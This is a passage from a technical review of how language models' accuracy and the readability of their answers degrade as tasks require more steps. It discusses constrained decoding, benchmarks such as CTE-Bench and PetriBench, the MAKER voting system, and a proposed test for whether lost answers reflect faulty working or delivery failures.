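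*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a constraint of this kind can't make a correct answer less likely. *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. The constraint divides the probability of the correct answer by the *Z* of every step that leads to it. Since *Z* is never more than 1, this division never lowers the probability. On the short task, *Z* is 0.7, so the probability of a correct answer rises from 60% to 85.7% (0.6 / 0.7).

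The proof assumes the prompt and working stay the same and the rules allow the correct answer. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Every wrong answer that the rules allow gets the same kind of boost, so the constraint guarantees syntax but not correctness.

Lee and colleagues found that enforcing an output format slightly lowered accuracy. In six open models, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt asked for the format, and 55.7% when the format was also enforced. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, since accuracy usually fell before any constraint was active.

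The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues also applied the rules to the reasoning that the model wrote inside the structured output, which could have changed that reasoning. They also searched invalid outputs for an answer, and for MATH they used a second model as a judge, so invalid outputs could still be marked correct. With a strict parser, the constraint would have looked much more beneficial. If valid and invalid outputs were equally accurate, strict accuracy would be about 32% without the constraint (55.7% × 57.3%) and 51% with it (92.2% × 55.7%). The constraint can therefore look slightly harmful or very useful, depending on the parser.

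### Valid but empty or incomplete answers

Even with constrained decoding, a token limit can cut off an output before its closing brace, which may explain some of the 7.8% of outputs that remained invalid.

A finished output can also be correctly formatted but contain no answer. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, a tag-based format, on GPT-5.4-nano, its accuracy on MATH fell by 59 points. In one output, the model filled the answer field with the placeholder "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its outputs also shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With the same XML prompt and constraint, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output focused on JSON.

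A parser that accepts any text between answer tags would count the placeholder as readable. Stricter rules, which Nguyen and colleagues call validity constraints, can exclude it by allowing only certain kinds of answer. For competition problems, the rules allow only whole numbers from 0 to 999. In another task, the model joins the last letters of four or eight names, and the answer must have exactly that many letters. These constraints gave gains of up to 17.4%, and the gains were more consistent than those from format rules alone.

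These rules still can't check the content. If a model skips one of eight names, the rules force it to write an eighth letter, which may be wrong. Rules requiring six totals on six lines would fix the merged lines in the running sum, but not a subtraction error. In the copying task, rules that allowed only the exact numbers in the right order would work, but then an ordinary program could write the list without a language model. Haque and colleagues recommend leaving exact copying to such tools.

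### Formatting after the working

It is safest to apply a format constraint after the model has worked out its answer. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then put their answer into the required format in a second step. This improved accuracy significantly over doing both at once in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. The second step roughly doubled the number of tokens.

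Reasoning models already reason freely before they write a formatted answer. When Lee and colleagues turned thinking on, the loss from structured formats almost disappeared on the reasoning tasks, although accuracy worsened significantly in 11 of the 72 combinations. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that lets the model reason freely and constrains only the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens per output.

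All of these methods hide how often a model would have failed to give a readable answer without them. A study of task depth that uses constrained decoding should therefore also run a sample of problems at each depth without the constraint.

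## Cases where accuracy falls and answers stay readable

On some deep tasks, models keep to the required format without any constraint on their output, and their answers are simply wrong.

### Grids, variables and alliances

The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark by Chapra and colleagues has three tasks, each with 5 to 50 steps:

- Grid: the model applies rotations, shifts and corner swaps to a 3×3 grid of numbers.
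- Variables: the model updates seven variables, which must always hold different digits.
- Alliances: each step adds an alliance or rivalry between two of ten agents, and the model has to work out every other relationship that follows from it.

The five models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Chapra and colleagues had no access to dedicated reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not apply to them. These are the accuracies of the three strongest models, with the share of malformed answers over all depths:

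| Task and model | 5 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Claude | 57.5% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Grid, Gemini | 65% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grid, DeepSeek | 70% | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Variables, Claude | 97.5% | 80% | 55% | 0% |
| Variables, Gemini | 55% | 25% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Variables, DeepSeek | 37.5% | 30% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Alliances, Claude | 35% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
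| Alliances, Gemini | 32.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Alliances, DeepSeek | 20% | 0% | 0% | 4.8% |

On the grid, Gemini's accuracy fell by 65 points with no malformed answers. GPT-4o mini and Llama gave malformed answers at most 2% of the time on every task, but beyond five steps they solved at most 2.5% of the problems.

The rows with 4% to 6% malformed answers are harder to interpret because the rates combine all depths. DeepSeek's 5.5% on the variables task is about 22 outputs. If they all came from the 50-step problems, more than half of the model's 40 answers there would be malformed. Truncated outputs are a separate category, and Chapra and colleagues don't say how many there were. Truncation is unlikely to explain the grid results, because outputs averaged only about 1,500 tokens at 50 steps.

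Their parser is strict, so it should overcount format failures rather than miss them. They checked 150 borderline outputs by hand and found no wrong answers marked as correct. The parser had wrongly rejected about 2% of these outputs because they used unusual separators.

The wrong answers look well formed. In one case, Llama had to rotate the grid 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / 7 8 9 clockwise, which gives 7 4 1 / 8 5 2 / 9 6 3. It wrote the mirror image, 3 2 1 / 6 5 4 / 9 8 7, which is just as easy to parse. On the variables task, 69.5% of failures broke the rule that all the digits must differ.

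A model can reach a correct answer after making a mistake in its working. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers came after a wrong intermediate state. For Claude on the alliances task, 56% did.

Chapra and colleagues also tried to improve Claude's results on 15-step alliance problems by changing the prompt. Claude failed all 20 problems with or without an instruction to restate all the agents' beliefs after every step. Giving each agent a numbered slot raised the score to four out of 20. Four correct answers are too few to say much, but they suggest that the layout of the working can affect accuracy even when the answer is readable.

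### What the retention figure leaves out

Chapra and colleagues summarize each model's results on a task as a retention rate *p*, which is 1 − *e* in the curve they fit. Accuracy on that curve drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. Claude's retention is 98.7% on the variables task, which gives 53 steps, and 86.3% on the alliances task, which gives 4.7 steps.

The rate fits some models well and others badly. Going by the published accuracies, the curve explains about 92% of the variation for Gemini on the grid but only about a quarter for Claude. DeepSeek's retention of 95.5% on the variables task predicts an accuracy of 79% at five steps, but the model scored 37.5%. Its accuracy then rose to 52.5% at 20 steps before falling again.

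DeepSeek must therefore have a source of error that doesn't build up with depth. It may misread one of the operations, for example, or break the rule about different digits from the start. A single retention rate spreads such errors over all the steps and makes the effect of depth look more regular than it is.

### Forty predictions about a changed service

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a small piece of software behaves after someone changes it. The model receives the code of a service, such as a bank ledger or a rate limiter (which blocks users who send too many requests), some earlier calls with the service's responses, and one change to the code or the stored data. It then predicts the responses to 40 future calls, writing each as JSON. Each model makes 10,200 predictions across 255 scenarios, and a program checks them by running the changed service.

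One mistake can affect later predictions. In one scenario, the change makes the rate limiter reject any request of size 1, so it rejects call 8, and its counter is 3 instead of 4 after call 9. A model that misses the rejection will probably get the counter wrong too.

The test has three versions. In "answers revealed", the prompt shows the correct responses to recent calls. In "no feedback", it leaves out all the earlier future calls. In "free rollout", it shows the model's own earlier predictions, so errors can carry forward as they do in a running sum. This table shows how many of the 255 free-rollout scenarios were still entirely correct after a given number of calls:

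| Model | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 188 | 65 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 166 | 58 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 169 | 31 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 137 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

For DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, at most 0.5% of responses were unreadable in any version. If each response independently had a 0.5% chance of being unreadable, 82% of the 40-call runs would have no unreadable responses, so unreadable responses explain very little of the decline in accuracy.

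Sonnet's responses were unreadable much more often, at 14.3% with answers revealed, 13.5% with no feedback and 16.7% in free rollout. At 16.7% per call, fewer than one run in a thousand would have 40 readable responses in a row. Sonnet's score of zero at 40 calls would therefore be likely even if it tracked the service perfectly.

Sonnet's individual predictions are more informative. It got 61.8% of all responses right with answers revealed and 29.6% in free rollout. Under the midpoint rule, lost answers account for only 1.3 points of that 32.2-point difference. This supports Zhang's conclusion that formatting doesn't explain the gap between versions, although formatting does lower all of Sonnet's scores.

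Zhang doesn't say what was wrong with Sonnet's responses. Sonnet may have wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code block, as *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) found with two other Claude models. Removing the wrapping made 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 wrapped outputs valid, but only 290 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 640. Sonnet 4.6 had no parse failures on TRACEBench, so it can follow a JSON format under at least some prompts.

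The design of CTE-Bench also helps keep answers readable. Each prediction is a separate request, so the fortieth answer is about as short as the first. The model has more history to track but never has to produce one very long output.

### Turning reasoning on

All the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen results above are with reasoning turned off. Zhang also ran DeepSeek V4-Flash with reasoning on and a limit of 12,000 tokens. Accuracy in this table covers only the responses that the change to the service affects, because a model could get 75.7% of all responses right by ignoring the change:

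| Version | Reasoning | Readable | Accuracy on affected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers revealed | Off | 100% | 62.3% |
| Answers revealed | On | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| No feedback | Off | 100% | 24.6% |
| No feedback | On | 90.9% | 34.5% |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but less likely to give a readable answer. It gave more unreadable responses without feedback, when it had to work out the state of the service from the original history. That probably takes longer reasoning, and some responses may have hit the token limit, though Zhang doesn't report how the unreadable ones ended. The runs were also three months apart, so a change to DeepSeek's service could have contributed.

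The loss of readable answers canceled much of the benefit of reasoning. Without feedback, reasoning raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.9% across all responses. Among readable responses, accuracy with reasoning was 45.0%.

### Petri nets and one unreliable model

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on Petri nets, which engineers use to describe systems with many processes running at once. A Petri net has places, which hold counters, and transitions. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough counters. It then removes those counters and adds new ones to its output places.

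The benchmark has 4,800 questions at three difficulty levels. Some ask whether the system can get stuck or whether a transition can ever fire. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for all 36 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

Difficulty matches task depth most closely in the questions that ask for the smallest number of firings needed to reach a target. That number is 20 to 50 on easy questions, 80 to 110 on medium ones and 140 to 170 on hard ones. Some of the results were:

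| Model and reasoning effort | 20–50 firings | 80–110 firings | 140–170 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, high | 100% | 95.2% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 82.0% | 64.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 91.8% | 81.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 99.2% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 98.5% | 74.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, high | 72.5% | 30.2% | 17.2% |

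DeepSeek V4 Flash had far more failed responses than any other model. Most contained no answer the parser could extract, and a minority hit the output limit. Koussios and colleagues combine the failures from all difficulty levels, so their results don't show whether the model had more of these failures on harder questions.

The correct answer to half of the true-or-false questions is "true", so a model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, should score about 50%. On questions about whether a transition is permanently unable to fire, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 62.5% on easy nets, 42.5% on medium ones and 34.0% on hard ones. If its readable answers were at least as accurate as coin flips, at least 1 − 2 × 0.34 = 32% of its answers on hard nets and 15% on medium ones must have been unreadable. With 200 questions per level, each minimum is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either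 way.

The share of lost answers probably rises with difficulty, but this isn't certain. The model could also have lost 32% of its answers at the easy level, but then 92% of the readable ones would have to be correct. DeepSeek V3.2, an older model with an 8,192-token limit, shows no such trend. It scored between 37.5% and 39% on the same type of question at every level, so it probably lost at least a fifth of its answers even on easy nets.

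Gemini 3.8 Flash may be another case of lost answers. On the deepest firing questions, its accuracy was 36.8% at medium effort but 7.8% at high effort. On the other five types of hard question, it did better at high effort. The model may have reached its limit of 65,536 tokens when it reasoned for longer, which would explain this pattern, but Koussios and colleagues don't discuss this.

The parser may hide some losses on the numerical questions, because it falls back on the last whole number in the text.

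### Boolean formulas with and without code

Frontier models also fail on a task they can easily solve with a program. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses formulas in GF(2), a number system with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Each formula is a sum of terms, and each term is a product of variables, so a term equals 1 only if all its variables do.

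The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 examples of inputs with their results, and has to find the next term. Suppose three known terms equal 1, 0 and 1 on some example, and the result is 1. The known terms add up to 0 modulo 2, so the next term must equal 1, which means all its variables equal 1 in that example. By combining such clues, the model can work out which three of 12 variables belong to the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

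Greater depth here means more known terms to calculate and cancel. About half of them are active in each example, so with 127 known terms, a model that uses all 32 examples must evaluate about 2,000 terms. To have an even chance of making no mistakes, it needs an error rate below 0.035% per term.

Koplow and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 this task at high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to run code:

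| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, code | Opus, no code | Opus, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's requests with code failed because the server was overloaded. Without code, every request at the two larger depths completed, so service failures can't explain the collapse. But a completed response doesn't necessarily contain an answer, and Koplow and colleagues don't report how many did. The accuracy figures don't show this either, because guessing scores almost the same as giving no answer. The study is therefore strong evidence that accuracy falls with depth, but weaker evidence that answers stay readable.

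A further test shows why running the code matters. Two small Qwen3 reasoning models solved a step with code, and the testers then turned code execution off but left the program and its output in the conversation. On the next step, the models scored 0.2% and 0.4%, and three chances to revise their answers didn't help. They could still see a method that had worked, but they couldn't carry it out themselves. In Lawsen's Tower of Hanoi test, too, the computer carries out the method for the model.

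### What separates the two kinds of result

The studies differ in whether the models reason at length, how many tokens they can use and what they have to write:

| Test | Reasoning and token limit | Form of the answer | Lost answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapra and colleagues | No reasoning models | A grid, a set of digits or a relationship | 0% to 5.5%, not counting truncation |
| Zhang, three models | Off | One JSON response per call | At most 0.5% |
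| Zhang, DeepSeek V4-Flash | On, 12,000 tokens | One JSON response per call | 5.5% to 9.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | On, 8,192 tokens | JSON list of steps and an answer | 37% at the hardest level |
| Panda and colleagues | Mostly reasoning models, 32,768 tokens, then a rerun at each model's maximum | One tagged number | About 11% at 5 steps and 35% at 95 |

Long reasoning is the most plausible explanation for the difference. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek V4-Flash, because only the reasoning setting and the token limit change between its runs on the same task. The model also lost many answers on PetriBench with reasoning on. However, reasoning doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5-mini lost no answers on TRACEBench.

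Model size matters less than Panda and colleagues' arithmetic test might suggest. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, and nearly all its CTE-Bench responses were readable. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters in total and was the least reliable model in PetriBench. A small model can apparently keep to a short format, at least when it doesn't have to write thousands of tokens first.

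The effect of answer format is harder to judge. Panda and colleagues asked for a single tagged number, which is simpler than JSON, but their models lost far more answers than Zhang's did. Panda's conflicting instructions may be part of the reason. No study in the table varies the answer format and the length of the working separately at each depth, so their effects can't be told apart.

A high token limit doesn't always prevent losses. Koussios and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Flash write up to 128,000 tokens per answer, and most of its failed responses ended before reaching that limit.

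### The newest models

There seem to be no public figures on how often the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, fail to give readable answers as tasks require more steps. *CueClash* (2026) reports overall rates for some recent models on questions about the positions of objects in images. None of Opus 5.5's 1,800 responses had an unreadable answer, while 2.2% of Grok 4.7's responses did, all of them truncated. These questions don't require long chains of steps, so the rates could be higher on tasks that do.

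These models still do worse on longer tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), AI agents repeatedly extend their own code. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps but completed only 18.5% of the tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each segment about 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six segments, their pass rates fell to 47% and 16%, and the gap between them grew.

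Benchmarks like these usually check the files or programs an agent produces rather than a written answer. An agent that stops without finishing can fail the same check as one that finishes with a bug.

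## What a lost answer says about the working before it

When an answer is missing, the model may already have lost track of the problem, or it may have had a correct result that never reached the parser. A larger token limit or a better parser can help only if the result was correct.

### Two hypotheses

According to the symptom hypothesis, a lost answer is a sign that the working has already gone wrong. For example, a model may make an addition error and then keep checking totals that don't make sense until it hits the token limit.

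According to the delivery hypothesis, the working is sound and the answer is lost for another reason, such as a low token limit or a missing tag. The cut-off output in the running sum is an example, since every line in it is correct.

Both kinds of loss can occur in the same model, so the useful question is how common each one is. The hypotheses make different predictions:

| What a tester could do | Symptom hypothesis | Delivery hypothesis |
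|---|---|---|
| Check the last total before the loss | Wrong more often than in readable outputs at the same step | Wrong about as often |
| Recover the missing answer | Usually wrong | As accurate as the readable answers |
| Plant an error early in the working | More answers go missing | No change in lost answers |

The second row concerns *u*, the unknown share of lost outputs that would have been correct. This share would be close to zero under the symptom hypothesis and close to conditional accuracy under the delivery hypothesis.

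Hard problems can cause both long working and errors, so outputs with lost answers could contain more errors than readable ones even if errors have no effect on whether an answer is lost.

Earlier sections give some evidence for both hypotheses. Zhou and colleagues found long but valid working in all the lost DeepSeek-R1 outputs they read, which fits the delivery hypothesis. Duan and colleagues found that working often becomes circular in meaning before any text repeats, which fits the symptom hypothesis better, although circular working can still contain the right total. In Panda and colleagues' longest procedures, the first error came after only about 27 of 95 steps on average, but that average doesn't separate lost outputs from readable ones.

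### One million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built MAKER, a system that treats long or misformatted responses as warning signs. MAKER solves the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt asks for a single move and gives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. The model replies with the next move and the resulting disk positions, and MAKER puts both into the next prompt.

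For every move, MAKER collects several responses and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of any other. It discards responses that exceed 750 tokens or fail a format check, and requests new ones. It completed the whole puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model.

To see what the length rule removes, Meyerson and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of voting. Roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter responses was wrong, but the error rate jumped to around one in ten beyond about 700 tokens.

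This is good evidence that errors are more common when the working is unusually long, but nine out of ten of the long responses were still right, so length was a poor guide to whether any particular response was wrong. If a 700-token limit had cut off the long responses, most of the lost answers would have been correct.

One published response shows how an error can lead to a lost answer. The only legal move was to put disk 3 on the first peg, because the instructions ruled out moving disk 1. The model thought it could also move disk 2, which was underneath disk 1, so it counted three legal moves when the instructions said there was exactly one. It went over the same disks repeatedly, at one point writing "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", until it reached 2,048 tokens in the middle of its final answer. This sequence fits the symptom hypothesis, but Meyerson and colleagues chose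 the response for its length, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Weaker evidence on format

Meyerson and colleagues also compared a parser that repaired common formatting faults with one that discarded faulty responses. They counted collisions, or moves where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 responses, the puzzle's 1,048,575 moves should produce about one collision (1,048,575 × 0.001² ≈ 1).

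The paper plots the counts but doesn't list them. With a high token limit, there were many more collisions than expected, especially with the repairing parser. The discarding parser produced fewer, so some of the responses it removed must have been wrong, and the errors must have clustered on particular moves.

However, besides checking the format, the discarding parser requires the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. If a model leaves out disk 13 while copying the position, the parser rejects the response even if every bracket is in place. That is an error in the state, so rejecting it doesn't show that responses with bad brackets also tend to have bad reasoning.

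Meyerson and colleagues say that misformatted answers in their early tests more often came from confused responses, but give no error rate for them. A better test would count how many of the responses with faulty punctuation contained the right move.

Wrong answers can also be correctly formatted. One move needed 18 votes because several responses treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg, when it was disk 2, and placed disk 13 on that peg. The resulting positions contained all 20 disks in valid lists, so neither rule would have removed them.

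### Why discarding can pay off

A system can benefit from discarding flagged responses even when most of them are correct. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of the whole task as

cost ≈ c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)),

where *c* is the cost of one response, *s* the number of steps and *k* the lead that an answer needs in the vote. The share of responses that pass the checks is *v*, and the accuracy of those responses is *p*. In other words, *v* and *p* are the PAR and conditional accuracy for a single step.

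The required lead depends on *p*. Here is the calculation for the 20-disk puzzle with invented rates and a 95% chance of finishing without an error:

| | No checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that pass (*v*) | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy of those responses (*p*) | 99% | 99.9% |
| Lead needed (*k*) | 4 | 3 |
| Total responses | 4.28 million | 3.32 million |

The checks discard 5% of responses but reduce the total needed by 22%, because each move needs fewer votes. Most of the discarded responses were correct. Without checks, 99% of all responses are right. The checks accept 95% of responses, and 99.9% of those are right, which accounts for 94.9% of the total. The other 4.1 points are among the discarded 5%, so 82% of the discarded responses were correct.

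Discarding responses usually raises the cost if the required lead stays the same. For example, if the same checks raised accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.9%, the lead would still be 3 and the cost would rise by about 5%. In the real run, long responses were too rare to change the lead, and the checks helped mainly by reducing collisions.

MAKER's length rule also doesn't apply directly to deep tasks, because the working for a 100-step sum has to be long, while a response that covers one move doesn't. A tester would need to look for working that is long for its number of steps. MAKER avoids depth almost entirely, because every request starts from a stated position. As expected, the error rate per move hardly changed when the puzzle had more disks.

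### Errors that lead to more errors

If the symptom hypothesis explains why losses increase with depth, early errors should make later working worse. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running totals, though they measured wrong answers rather than lost ones.

They start with the simple case of a constant accuracy *p* per step and no corrections, where a model completes *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* gives the longest task it can manage:

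H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of one half, the task length *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 steps at 99.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the task length.

Real models didn't keep a constant error rate. In one test, each message contained one word, and the model had to look up the word's value and add it to a running total without showing any working. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by step 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, was correct in fewer than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% to produce that drop, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first step.

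The accuracy of individual updates also fell. Sinha and colleagues count an update as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline can't come only from carrying old mistakes forward.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at message 100, but they became less accurate as the history contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Because they planted the errors, differences in problem difficulty can't explain the effect.

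With thinking turned on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models at message 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also deletes the working from previous messages, so the model thinks about each new message separately. Earlier wrong answers still lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 models that were asked for a chain of thought.

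For reasoning models, this is evidence against the idea that errors in earlier answers gradually ruin later ones. But it doesn't show whether the same is true within a single long piece of working, where the model's own mistake at step 12 stays in the text and could still affect step 13.

Checking for errors can also cause a model to lose its answer. When Sinha and colleagues told Gemma 3 models to verify the previous total before each update, accuracy improved at first. But the checks filled the context window sooner, and performance then collapsed. A model could therefore lose its answer while checking totals that were all correct.

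### Lost answers in the running-total test

Sinha and colleagues also counted format errors, meaning answers without tags or without a valid whole number between them. The rate was around 10% overall, except for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote its calculation inside the tags, as in `<answer>39 + 51 = 90</answer>`. The parser rejects this answer even though the sum is right. The prompt banned text outside the tags, so the model had nowhere else to write its working. Other Qwen3 models did the same when given two numbers per message, and turning on thinking made the problem negligible.

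These losses support the delivery hypothesis, and so does a result for Gemma 3 12B. With ten numbers per message, the model's format error rate rose sharply to 100% once its context window was full.

Gemma 3 4B also ran out of space in its context window, but its accuracy had collapsed long before that. Nearly all of its lost outputs followed wrong totals, but the window would have filled up even without those errors. An error before a loss is therefore not enough to support the symptom hypothesis.

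Long tasks don't always produce many losses of either kind. With thinking on, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in a single message with an accuracy of at least 80%. An answer counts only if it is readable and right, so errors and losses together averaged at most about 0.01% per step.

### States that drift away from the truth

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, compared the states that models wrote down with the true ones. In their main task, a model has to rearrange a list into a target order by swapping neighboring items, writing out the list after every swap. Depth, the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle, went up to 60. For the 12 models they tested, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

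To measure drift, a program applies the model's own swaps and records the lists that they really produce. It then divides the number of lists that appear in both the true and the written sets by the number that appear in either. If the swaps produce A, B, C and D but the model writes A, B, X and Y, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. The average overlap fell quickly:

| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
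|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 83% | 72% | 45% | 23% | 11% | 4% |

After 50 steps, almost none of the written lists were correct. If the missing outputs are like the readable ones, the working behind them has usually gone wrong too. That would fit the symptom hypothesis's claim that the state is wrong when an answer is lost, but it wouldn't support the claim that the wrong state causes the loss, because the readable outputs would be wrong just as often.

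The overlap measure also doesn't separate wrong states from unreadable ones, because it counts any step that the program can't parse as an error. In Guo and colleagues' other figures, the outputs contained about 36% fewer distinct lists after 50 steps than the swaps in those outputs had passed through, compared with only 4% fewer after five steps. This gap arises when a model repeats a list or writes a step that the program can't read, so at least one of these problems became more common as the working got longer.

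Errors were also 2.87 times as likely after an error (8.9%) as after a correct step (3.1%). In the curve Guo and colleagues fit for GPT-4o, the chance of error starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. Over 60 steps, that growth alone would make errors only about 1.1 times as likely after an error as after a correct step. The rest of the difference could be a direct effect of the first error, or some outputs could be more error-prone from the start. Sinha and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by planting the errors themselves.

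Guo and colleagues also sorted failed outputs by type. Circular reasoning, in which the model returns to states it has already visited, made up 5% of failures at depths up to 10 and 14% at depths beyond 40. In one output, the model alternated between the same two lists from step 15 onward. All the outputs in this analysis were readable, so circular working doesn't always end in a lost answer.

### The outputs left out of the analysis

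Guo and colleagues excluded 33 of the 2,880 failed outputs from the analysis of failure types. The program couldn't extract the states from 21 of them because of their format. The 8,192-token limit or a service timeout cut off the other 12.

The excluded outputs were only 1.1% of the sample, so including them could hardly have changed the percentages for each type of failure. But they are the outputs that could help decide between the two hypotheses, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether the states in them were right. A program could have checked the 12 incomplete outputs up to the point where they stopped.

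The rate could also be much higher on the deepest problems than it is overall. The sampling plan was to take up to five outputs from each of six depth ranges for each model-task pair. With 96 pairs, that gives at most 480 outputs from the deepest range. If all 33 exclusions came from that range, they would be 6.9% of those 480 outputs.

Even the total of 2,880 is doubtful. It is the maximum possible under the plan, but some tasks had no problems in the deepest ranges, so the real number should have been lower. Guo and colleagues also didn't record how often outputs hit the token limit in the full set of results, and they accept that the limit may explain part of the fall in accuracy at the greatest depths.

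### Failures after a program has solved the puzzle

Another test by Guo and colleagues gives unusually direct support for the delivery hypothesis. The models could call a program that finds the shortest solution, so they only had to give it the puzzle and report the result. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, they still failed 6% to 24% of the time. The researchers attribute these failures to formatting, parsing and copying.

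In this test, GPT-4o failed 5.8% of the time at depths up to 10 and 17.7% of the time at depths beyond 50. Giving an answer can therefore get harder with depth even when the model doesn't have to compute it, probably because a longer solution gives it more to copy. Guo and colleagues don't separate unreadable answers from readable ones with a copying error, so the rise in unreadable answers alone could be smaller.

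### Chaotic delays in looped models

Some missing answers may fit neither hypothesis neatly, because the computation is stuck close to a solution. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, found such delays in looped models. These models repeatedly update a large set of internal numbers, without writing out their working, until the solution those numbers represent stops changing.

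Lai and colleagues ran each puzzle many times from slightly different starting numbers. On hard Sudokus and mazes, a tiny change at the start could greatly increase the number of rounds. Two runs might separate for a long time and then arrive at the same solution. Physicists call this behavior transient chaos.

The delays happened near states that held the model back temporarily. When Lai and colleagues decoded these states, they found nearly correct solutions. Sudoku grids had repeated digits, and maze paths led into dead ends. If a limit on the number of rounds stopped a run there, the state would be wrong, but a rerun from a different start might succeed quickly.

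The delays became more irregular as puzzles took more rounds to solve. For some mazes, difficulty meant the length of the shortest path, which is similar to task depth. For Sudoku, it meant the amount of backtracking an ordinary solver needed, which has more to do with search.

Lai and colleagues tested only looped reasoning models, though they describe their findings as general to reasoning models. The language model among them had just 140 million parameters. Nobody yet knows whether written working behaves the same way. They also left out groups of runs if more than 1% were still changing at the maximum number of rounds, which removed the cases most like a lost answer.

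### A test that would decide

None of these studies compares the states in lost and readable outputs for the same problems. A tester could do so with a running sum of 100 small numbers, since a program can check every total that the model writes:

1. Run each problem about 20 times with random sampling, so that some problems produce both lost and readable outputs.
2. In each lost output, find the last complete step and check its total. If the output ends in a loop, use the last step before the repetition starts.
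3. Check the total at the same step in the readable outputs for the same problem.
4. Cut the readable outputs off at that step, and ask the model for the current total in both groups.

Comparing results on the same problem removes differences in difficulty, and comparing them at the same step controls for errors that build up over time. The model should give the current total because the final one would require it to add numbers it hasn't reached yet.

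Suppose that the lost outputs end at step 70 and that 80% of the readable outputs have the right total at that step. If every loss is a delivery failure, about 80% of the lost outputs should also have the right total. If only 50% do, some losses are delivery failures and others are due to errors. Assuming that outputs lost because of an error never have the right total, delivery failures account for 50/80, or 62.5%, of the losses.

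The test needs only about 79 independent outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. The tester should analyze truncated, looping and malformed outputs separately, since each kind could have a different cause.

### Getting an answer out of unfinished working

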